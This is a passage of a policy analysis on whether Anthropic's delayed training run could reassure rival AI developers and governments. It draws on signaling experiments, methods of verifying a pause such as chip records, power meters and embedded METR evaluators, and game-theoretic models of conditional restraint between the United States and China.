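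But restrained players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes had chosen favorable conditions. In 14 of their 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the theory predicts that two restrained players will always cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the cooperation rate for these pairs peaked at just over 40% at any level of stakes. With high trust, it peaked at 54%. With low trust, 60% to 80% of the pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes. Low initial trust was a more serious obstacle than Kydd's model implies.

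Much of this caution cost the players money. When trust was high and the first-round stakes were 60% of the second-round stakes, a restrained player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating at the start and $0.65 by refusing. Yet in the conditions where cooperation was the better choice, restrained players refused 43.4% of the time.

Players who refused to cooperate were also worse at judging others. When their partner cooperated, their estimate of the probability that the partner was restrained rose by about 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated. Practice did not help, since behavior hardly changed between early and late games.

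Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst about others is a trait only some people have, rather than something rivalry forces on everyone. A restrained developer's well-judged pause could therefore fail to reassure a restrained rival company if that company's leaders have this trait.

### Records of kept and broken promises

People may also believe a government because it has kept its word before. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents acted as policy advisers in an imagined 2025 crisis. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused.

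The researchers varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region. They also told half the respondents that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and the other half that China had since pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then judged whether China would challenge American forces in the region even if it got the Diaoyu Islands. On a five-point scale, a record of restraint raised their confidence in China's assurance by 0.34 points, while Chinese military superiority lowered it by 0.18. Superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by 0.40 points, but the record of restraint had no effect on it. Respondents were about 13% less willing to resist China's demand if it had kept its word to Vietnam.

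If this applies to AI, a leading developer can sustain a longer pause than its rivals but also has more need of one, because its promises are harder to believe. A record of restraint might compensate, since its effect in the experiment was nearly twice that of military superiority, and Cebul and colleagues found no sign that it worked less well for a stronger China. But the effect was modest, accounting for only about 2% of the variation in how respondents judged the assurance.

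In the story about Vietnam, a China that broke its agreement had also behaved more aggressively. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) separated the two factors. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military buildup in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Some also learned that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The buildup was the same with or without this information, so any difference in responses had to come from the broken commitment.

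Takei found that Americans were more forgiving when an ally broke a commitment than when a rival did. Respondents rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. Learning that China had broken a commitment lowered its score by 0.40, and the share who said they were likely to believe it fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the score fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the five-point drop in the share likely to believe it was not statistically significant.

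A broken commitment did less damage on Takei's other measures, which were support for the new policy, willingness to cooperate with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and none showed that China lost more than Japan. Respondents who doubted a government's promises were often still willing to cooperate with it on shared concerns.

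This loss of credibility could tie a developer's hands if it had publicly promised to pause until a certain date. A competitor would probably judge a breach harshly, as Americans did with China. But Takei notes that the experiment measured only the damage after a breach. Whether the prospect of such damage makes people believe a promise is still unknown. A developer that reserves the right to resume whenever it likes would avoid the penalty, because resuming would break no promise.

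### Punishment at home

A leader who breaks a promise of restraint might also lose support at home. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested whether Americans would punish a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joined it. Participants disapproved more of such a president, according to Takei, and Quek later got a similar result. But Takei and Phil Paolino could not reproduce this finding when they repeated the Levy team's experiment in 2023, so it is uncertain whether voters reliably punish leaders for breaking such promises.

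Such a penalty can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, found that people in a threatened country recognize that a foreign leader would lose support at home by backing down. That result concerns threats, where the evidence for a penalty is stronger than it is for promises of restraint. If voters' reactions to broken promises of restraint are as unpredictable as the failed replication suggests, a foreign government has little reason to count on a penalty.

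### From survey respondents to people in charge

Apart from the Israeli study, these researchers recruited their participants in the United States, and none tested Chinese officials or AI company executives. They give reasons to think the direction of their results would carry over. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that political elites are more patient than the public and better at thinking several moves ahead, so elites should care at least as much about whether a rival will keep its word later. When the researchers looked only at respondents who resembled policymakers, they found much the same pattern.

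The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may be more rational than students, in which case reassurance would succeed more often than in their laboratory. But their players risked only a dollar or two, and a government that fears for its survival may be more cautious. Quek's respondents also knew exactly what the signal had cost, whereas a rival of Anthropic would have to estimate the cost from outside and might suspect the company of exaggerating it.

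An experiment with unnamed countries leaves out what the two sides already think of each other. Takei's results suggest this is a large omission, since the same broken commitment damaged China's credibility more than twice as much as Japan's. Executives at rival AI companies have watched one another for years, and their opinions of one another may affect how they interpret a pause more than its length does.

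Governments and companies also don't form beliefs the way a single respondent does. According to Alibek, his superior presented the 1991 tour of American sites as proof of a weapons program. No participant in these experiments had a budget or a career that depended on the other side being dangerous. The results are therefore better evidence of what an analyst in Beijing might privately conclude from a pause than of what the leadership would be told.

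Testing decision-makers directly would help, but there are too few of them for precise results. Takei calculated that an experiment needs about 392 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. With 30 senior officials in each group, an experiment would detect an effect as large as the one Cebul and colleagues found for a record of restraint only about one time in five.

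## What can a rival see of an AI pause?

A sacrifice that rivals can't observe won't change what they believe. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's delayed training run comes from Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports Amodei's statement of 30 November 2026 that the company would extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of restraint than a stop to repair a dangerous flaw would be. But a competitor can't check the reason for the delay and would struggle to confirm that the delay is happening.

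To verify a halt, governments need to know where AI chips are, how developers use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a verification guide from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about where the chips are and, after a delay of some months, about what the models can do. It is much harder to see how developers use the chips, which may be the only thing a pause changes.

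### Buildings, electricity and chip orders

Satellite images show where a company is building data centers, and the size of the cooling equipment and power lines indicates roughly how many chips the buildings can hold. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining how its owner uses it, and proposes using satellite images only to supplement stronger methods.

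A busy data center might be training a model or serving customers, because the same chips can do both. Training changes the model's weights and serving does not, but both keep the chips mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which uses electricity and gives off heat. Some training also includes the same work as serving. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the model writes many answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favor the better ones.

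A power meter inside the building would reveal more than a satellite. Pretraining runs thousands of chips in sync, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, whereas customer demand varies with the time of day. But this pattern is only a clue, especially at a company like Anthropic that runs everything on one shared pool of computing. If Anthropic used the chips from a delayed run to serve customers, its total power use might not change.

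Rapid growth also makes a pause hard to see. Anthropic's computing bill almost quadrupled in a year. If its power use grew at the same rate, that use would rise by about 17% in six weeks. A developer growing that fast could leave a tenth of its chips idle and still use about 5% more electricity at the end of the six weeks than at the start.

A rival can learn from chip orders what a developer plans for the coming years, but not what it is doing this month. Anthropic's long-term computing contracts show that it expects to keep building large models. The contracts are also consistent with a six-week delay, because a company that plans to resume work after the delay will still need the chips.

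### Models, staff and company statements

New models are released too late to show whether a developer is training now. METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's pace of progress, learned of three unreleased models there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the first model had been finished for at least three months but was still not public.

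A release during a pause is equally hard to interpret. The two models that Anthropic released on 9 November do not show that it was training in November, because it had presumably finished them earlier. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. This is another form of restraint, but it means competitors no longer get even late evidence of training from those releases.

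Employees know much sooner whether a run has stopped, and some might speak up if their company lied about it. Their estimates of how much a pause has slowed the company are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated the company's overall speedup at about twofold. It considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had answered them with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally.

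Rivals have some reason to believe a company's official statements. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so investors could sue if it misled them about a delay that affects its revenue. But investors mainly need to know when a product will arrive, not what each chip is doing. Outsiders also can't see whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, because that work happens inside the company.

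### One stopped run and all the others

Suppose a developer invites inspectors to confirm that it has stopped one training run. They could check the chips assigned to the run, the job records and the date of the last saved copy of the model. If these were all consistent with a stop, the inspectors could be fairly confident that this run had stopped, but they would not know what the developer's other chips were doing.

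Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organization RAND, build their analysis around this difference. A verifier first has to check that the declared uses of computing are what the developer claims and that they comply with the rules. It then has to rule out undeclared uses by accounting for all the work done in known data centers and checking that no other data centers exist. According to Baker and colleagues, the whole system is only as reliable as its weakest part, so excellent evidence that one run has stopped can't make up for ignorance about the rest.

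A rough example shows how accurate the records would need to be. A developer with 100,000 chips has 4.2 million chip-days of computing available during a six-week pause, a chip-day being what one chip can do in a day. If records of customer service and small experiments account for 3.9 million of these, the missing 300,000 would be enough to run 5,000 chips for two months. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips over multiple months as large-scale AI development, so a 7% gap in the records could matter.

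Baker and colleagues started from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and their method resembles the way the agency's inspectors accounted for South Africa's uranium. Chip use is harder to account for, because inspectors can still weigh uranium years later, but a chip keeps no lasting trace of its past work unless someone records it at the time. A developer that wants to prove a pause therefore has to arrange for trustworthy records before the pause starts.

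A developer that continues its research during a pause can recover most of the time it loses by delaying a training run. Even with complete records of computing use, inspectors would have to know what the experiments were for to judge whether the developer was losing its lead because of the pause. This makes a rule against large training runs much easier to check than a rule against becoming more capable.

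Checking for other runs also exposes more secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's account of their work describes an ideal scheme in which one side proves its compliance while both keep their most important secrets. A developer can prove that one run has stopped by opening one set of records, but to prove that no other run exists, it must give inspectors some view of everything its chips do, including its most valuable research.

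### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six methods and think that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own:

| Method | What it could show | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Some versions are common, but technical problems remain and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
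| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to all the computing done | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but analyzing the readings poses unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations of any kind that employees know about | Ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
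| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what the developer claims | Simple and familiar from other fields, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence services | Violations of any kind | In use already, but other countries find the results hard to check |

The three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend funding, trial programs and deliberate attempts to break the equipment. They based their judgments on published research and 18 expert interviews, and presented them in a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

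In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) was still describing what new verification tools could do. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter Amodo, argues that such tools would let both countries slow AI development without naive trust. That may be right in the long run, but a six-week pause could end before anyone had installed them. For now, a developer that pauses on its own initiative has to rely mainly on people to verify the pause.

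### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider to whom a company gives access similar to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six METR staff members. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

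UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe what Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the six researchers as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes METR sound more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR and set the terms, whereas a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

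METR's findings about Anthropic's pace came from a separate project with weaker terms. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, stressed this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, Anthropic also withheld some information it considered too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

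METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress in October 2026 was double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

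### What the findings say about restraint

In September 2026, while METR was still working on its study, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. METR found that Anthropic itself was speeding up at the time. The postponed run was due to start in November, after METR finished collecting data on 29 October. The published study therefore doesn't contradict the delay, but only the embedded team could confirm it.

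The project also shows that evaluators should look for the training run itself, since they can't reliably infer a short pause from a company's progress. METR spent 11 weeks with data that no other outsider had seen, and its estimate of Anthropic's pace still ranged from 1.3 to 3. A complete stop for six weeks would reduce a year's progress by about 12%, lowering a pace of 1.9 to 1.7, which is too small a change for METR to have detected. But METR was able to report the months in which the unreleased models had finished training.

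Inside access gave METR information that the public didn't have. Anthropic had published a speedup of 1.7 for its models. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

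An evaluator that never contradicts its host has little credibility, but METR has contradicted Anthropic. In May 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and that its questions were not detailed enough. The November finding is less convincing evidence of independence because Anthropic was about to sell shares, and many investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

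METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to ETV Bharat, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It might lose both if it displeased the companies too much. A rival may therefore wonder how bluntly METR would report a broken promise, although METR would probably lose its reputation if it kept quiet about one.

The six people on the embedded team have internal tools and colleagues who talk freely, so they would probably notice a very large run that Anthropic had not mentioned. They are much more likely to notice one than the researchers on the earlier project, who depended on what the company gave them. But the team has the same access as a risk assessment team, which may not include every computer, and Anthropic has not published a full list of what the six can see. Until it does, METR could truthfully report that its staff have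 found no other run, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

### Would Beijing believe an American evaluator?

Competing American laboratories, particularly OpenAI, whose models METR has also tested, have good reason to take METR seriously, but the Chinese government has less. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Officials who see a private company this way may see METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, the same way. They also can't check METR's work, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from the published report.

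Beijing might still believe some of what METR reports. When an American evaluator announces that an American company is speeding up, Chinese officials have little reason to suspect a trick, since the news gives them a reason to hurry. They would have to be more suspicious of an announcement that the company had stopped, because it could be meant to make them relax. METR's work at Anthropic may so far have given China better evidence of acceleration than it will ever give of restraint.

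Evaluators at Anthropic learn nothing about training runs at Google or in a government laboratory, but China's government is worried about the United States as a whole. Even if every American company accepted evaluators, as OpenAI has promised to do, someone would still have to check that the list of large data centers was complete.

A foreign government would want to rely on its own inspectors, or on an international team it had helped to choose. The private American seismologists in Kazakhstan brought their own instruments, so they did not have to trust Soviet readings. Baker and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, using monitoring devices that both sides have vetted and small computing clusters that both can physically guard. Inspectors could use these clusters to check a developer's records without taking the records home.

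The US government is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at present. In June 2026 it briefly barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and an inspector would have much more access than a customer. The precedents for foreign access involve allies. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a blog post, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether its developer is training another.

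An international inspectorate might be easier for both governments to accept. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the nuclear agency's methods could offer for AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability to attest independently to facts about an AI system, including how its developer trained it. To set up an inspectorate, governments would still have to agree on who could enter which buildings.

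*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups verification methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Some need almost none, some need its permission, and others depend on rules about the chips themselves. When one American company, such as Anthropic, pauses without any agreement between governments, Beijing can use only the first kind, which includes satellite images and its own intelligence services. It can compare this evidence with METR's reports and Anthropic's statements to investors. If all of these were consistent, Chinese analysts might accept that one postponed training run had not started, but they would still not know what Anthropic was using its other chips for.

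## Can a pause reassure because it can be ended?

A developer that has paused its training can promise conditional restraint, which means holding back for as long as its competitors do, because it still has the chips and staff to resume if they don't. A state that has cut up its missiles can't make the same promise, since it would need years to build new ones. Like tied hands, conditional restraint can hold back even an exploiting developer, but the penalty for cheating comes from the rival, which then resumes training too.

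### From Schelling to Axelrod

In 1961 Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a defense analyst, defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies that idea to an AI pause between two countries. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling had explained how such enemies might start cooperating. If two people each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does too, both will hesitate to go first. If they split the sum into many small payments, each can test the other's honesty while risking only one payment.

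In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar method for the Cold War, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a friendly step and takes it without waiting for an agreement. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes the steps as small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the next one can be bigger. If it doesn't, the first side can reverse its step.

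The Belfer Center article counts Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests as a success for GRIT. It adds that the two sides cut their production of bomb material, their defense budgets and their troops in Central Europe. But Washington and Moscow had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months before Kennedy's speech, so they might have looked for ways to cooperate even without GRIT.

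Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, studied why two sides would keep cooperating once they had begun. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. In this game each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. According to *Modeling Creativity* (2014), the most successful program, tit for tat, had only four lines of code. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move. Axelrod attributed such cooperation to "the shadow of the future", the prospect of meeting the same player again.

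### How fast a rival has to find out

Suppose two developers each gain *v* a month while both pause. If one secretly resumes training, it gains *g* a month instead, until the other finds out after *d* months. Then both race, which is worth zero to each. Each month counts *r* times as much as the month before.

A developer that always keeps its word gets *v* + *rv* + *r*²*v* + …, which adds up to *v*/(1 − *r*). A developer that cheats gets *g*(1 − *r*ᵈ)/(1 − *r*) before the race begins, and nothing afterwards. Restraint therefore holds if *v* is at least *g*(1 − *r*ᵈ).

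If *r* is 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 10*v*. With a detection lag of one month, cheating brings in *g* once, so it pays only if *g* is more than 10 times *v*. With a lag of six months, cheating is worth about 4.7*g*, and it pays as soon as *g* is more than about 2.1 times *v*. The table gives the largest *g* that restraint can withstand, as a multiple of *v*:

| Detection lag | *r* = 0.99 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 |
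|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 months | 34 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 17 | 2.1 | 1.02 |
| 12 months | 8.8 | 1.4 | 1.00 |

The condition doesn't depend on the other side's character, so two developers that think the worst of each other can both hold back if each would soon notice cheating and could still hurt the cheater by retaliating. Detection needn't be certain. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching a secret program in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because the cheater would gain only moderately from success and lose a lot if caught.

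The discount factor *r* reflects both impatience and the chance that the competition will end before a future benefit arrives. At 0.9 a month, a benefit one year away counts for only 28% of its value, and few governments are that impatient. But a developer that expects someone to win the AI race within a few months has little future cooperation to lose, and the right-hand column shows that even quick detection then does little to restrain it.

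A pause with a fixed end date has a related weakness. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that if both players know which round is the last, neither can later punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two developers would do better to renew their pause month by month, with no agreed final month.

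The model also doesn't show that anyone will start a pause. If each developer expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone. Gan also finds that racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible. A developer could use Osgood's small opening step to find out whether its rival would rather cooperate.

### Why a quick restart protects a rival

A side that cheats keeps its advantage until the other side is training again, so the lag has to include the time the other side needs to restart. A rival that notices after one month and takes five more to restart is as exposed as one that notices after six and restarts at once. The United States needed about eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did in 1961. With a lag that long and *r* at 0.9, the prospect of the other side restarting deters cheating only if *g* is below about 1.8*v*.

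Suppose a competitor is deciding whether to join an indefinite pause, and values each month 10% less than the one before. If the other side is honest, joining is worth 1 a month, or 10 in total. If the other side is secretly training, the competitor loses 2 a month until it notices and restarts its own training. If that takes two months, it loses 3.8, so it should join if it is more than 28% sure that the other side is honest. If it takes six months, it loses 9.4 and needs to be more than 48% sure.

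A competitor that can restart quickly needs less trust before it joins a pause. Other developers also have less to gain by deceiving it, since one that fakes a pause gets two months ahead of it instead of six.

Gan finds a similar effect in a more detailed model, in which both countries pay for monitoring. They pay only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than they gain from cooperating. If governments can respond to cheating immediately, mutual restraint can last until the 19th month of the pause. If they need one month to restart, it can last until the 15th, and if they need two, until the 11th. These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but they suggest that even a short delay in restarting could end restraint months earlier.

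A fast restart protects only the developer that has it, which is a problem when restart times differ. Suppose both developers detect cheating after one month, but one can restart in a month and the other needs five. Cheating against the fast developer is worthwhile only if *g* is above 5.3*v*, while cheating against the slow one is worthwhile if *g* is above 2.1*v*. If *g* is 3*v*, the slow developer will keep the deal and the fast one will break it. An offer to pause "as long as you do" is therefore less reassuring when it comes from a developer that could restart much faster than its rival. The fast developer could make its offer more reassuring by slowing its own restart or helping its rival prepare a quicker one.

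### Leads that outlast the lag

The calculation so far assumes that the cheat's advantage ends when the other side restarts. In reality the cheat would have a better AI model by then, and perhaps better tools for building the next one. Suppose this remaining lead is worth *h* a month permanently. Restraint then holds only if *v* is at least *g*(1 − *r*ᵈ) + *hr*ᵈ. With *r* at 0.9 and a one-month lag, the largest *g* at which restraint holds falls from 10*v* to 5.5*v* if *h* is half of *v*. If *h* equals *v*, the limit falls to *v*, however quickly the other side finds out.

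A piece in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that this danger is smaller than it looks because weapons and digital technologies spread quickly. On this view, neither the United States nor China is likely to win their competition for good, and a temporary lead would bring little reward. That may hold for most military uses of AI, but it is less convincing for AI that speeds up AI research, because the first developer to get such a system may increase its lead for some time before others can copy it.

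In Gan's results, the point in dispute strongly affects how long an agreement can last. Gan assumes that when two countries have equal ability, cheating succeeds once it produces a decisive lead. If six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, an agreement can't hold even at the start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress, the agreement can last about a year, and if it takes 18, almost two years.

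The danger also grows during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. After two years in which both countries keep to the pause, the gap in ability is the same, but the follower has so many more chips that it could catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have less than half the original time to discover a secret program and respond.

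This is awkward for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It includes a five-year joint pause, more than three times as long as restraint can last in Gan's main example. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the scenario's answer. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had added since signing it. Rivals would hold kill switches for each other's new chips, or build their data centers in third countries, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

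If new chips had kill switches, a country that broke the deal openly would have to race with its old chips. Kill switches would help less against secret cheating, because the cheat could use its new chips until someone noticed. They would also give each government the power to cripple the other's AI industry on a pretext.

### Whether the threat is believable

A rival will hold back only if it expects the paused developer to restart after a breach. The rival can easily believe this of a company that paused reluctantly, but less easily of one that paused because it thought further training might be catastrophic, since the training will be just as dangerous after a rival has cheated.

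In Gan's model, a country restarts if the influence it would recover is worth more than the extra expense and risk. In the main example, the influence is worth 1.2 and the expense and risk total 0.8, so the threat to end the pause is believable. Gan then tries much higher risks from the AI Futures Project, under which a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The race becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after six months of safety research, and by the 11th month monitoring has become too expensive. A developer that describes AI as extremely dangerous may persuade people that its pause is sincere while weakening its threat to restart.

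Anthropic's delayed training run involves no such threat, because Amodei tied its length to the company's safety work, not to what competitors do. Rivals can't prolong the delay by holding back or shorten it by racing, so it gives them no new reason to do either.

### False alarms

An alarm may go off when nobody has cheated, for instance because a data center is busy with new customers. Suppose this leads to a false accusation in 5% of months, and any accusation ends the pause for good. The pause then has a 46% chance of ending by mistake within a year. An honest developer expects 6.9*v* from the deal instead of 10*v*. Because it has less to lose by cheating, the largest *g* at which the pause still holds with a one-month lag also falls from 10*v* to 6.9*v*.

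Tit for tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "death spiral" that can follow if two players both use the strategy and one cheats by accident, so that each keeps punishing the other. A more generous version sometimes lets a breach go unpunished, which can break the cycle.

Two developers might instead agree to race for six months after an alarm and then pause again. With the same rate of false alarms, the deal is now worth 8.3*v* to an honest developer, but a one-month lag deters cheating only when the temptation is at most 4.3*v*, because a cheat also benefits from the next pause. This arrangement therefore suits rivals who expect many false alarms and little temptation to cheat. If the temptation is strong, they need better evidence before accusing each other, and collecting it may lengthen the lag.

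### Letting the other side pause

If a developer pauses first and asks for nothing in return, a rival can keep training openly and doesn't need to cheat. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom expert quoted in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), suspects AI companies of hoping for this: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

The model also covers a developer that pauses alone and says it will resume for good after two months unless its rival joins. The two months take the place of the detection lag, so the rival will join if *g* is less than 5.3*v*. Without a deadline, the rival will join only if it values mutual restraint more than racing against a competitor that has stopped, and such a rival would need little persuading.

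With a deadline, though, the rival gains most by training until the last day and then joining. The developer will be tempted to accept this because it wants the rival to stop. Short steps limit the gain, because a rival that waits until the end of a two-week offer gets only two more weeks of training.

The rival may also gain less from a pause than it hopes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't learn from American work. The estimate is based on the leading American laboratories having about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers,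 and they save more time by adopting methods that Americans have already tested. If American laboratories held back their new models for six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less American progress to learn from.

ChinaTalk concludes that American developers would lose some of their lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it. That makes a unilateral pause less risky, but not a better way to get a follower to hold back. A follower that slows down because it has less to copy has not chosen to hold back. And if the leader resumes development to punish the follower, it also gives the follower new models to copy.

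### Small matched steps

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a scheme similar to Osgood's method. Each company would delay its next major release by two weeks, then lengthen the delay by two weeks after every release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If a rival dropped out at the first step, a company would have lost two weeks, rather than the 12 it would have lost by starting with a 12-week pause. Release dates are public, so everyone would see a breach immediately.

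The scheme has a short detection lag because it regulates releases, but releases are the wrong thing to regulate if a rival fears the capability itself. An exploiting developer can also easily match small steps, as in Kydd's game. Small steps limit what a company can lose at each stage, but later, larger steps still need good monitoring.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that mutual self-interest can take the place of trust between governments. Both would suffer if people lost control of a powerful AI system, and it argues that Chinese leaders probably fear an accident at a hurried American laboratory more than one at home. Ahead of the September 2026 talks, it recommended modest steps such as creating an emergency channel, agreeing on a definition of a genuine security threat, and publishing both countries' research on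 controlling AI. The United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because safer Chinese models would be safer for Americans too. A step that benefits the country taking it reveals little about that country's intentions, but it can begin an exchange at no risk.

The United States and China have already practiced conditional restraint in trade. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how they imposed restrictions on each other in 2025, then negotiated to remove them. By the end of the year, Washington was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. It could do so without trusting China, because its restraint rested on the expectation that China would otherwise retaliate. But trade restrictions are public, so neither side had to search for hidden ones. The truce also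 had a drawback for Washington, which tolerated spying it might otherwise have punished.

Most campaigners for a pause want it to be conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, mocks opponents who treat every proposal for a mutual pause as a plan for America to stop alone. It quotes the campaigner David Krueger, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," is an argument against stopping alone. It would at most show that China will refuse an offer to stop only if China does too.

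Another critic, Dean Ball, does address a mutual pause. In questions reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, he asks who would decide when the conditions for ending it had been met, and what would happen if only one side thought they had. This matters for conditional restraint because a country that resumed development in good faith would look to the other as if it were cheating. Ball also asks whether the two governments would have to stop money and researchers from moving to third countries.

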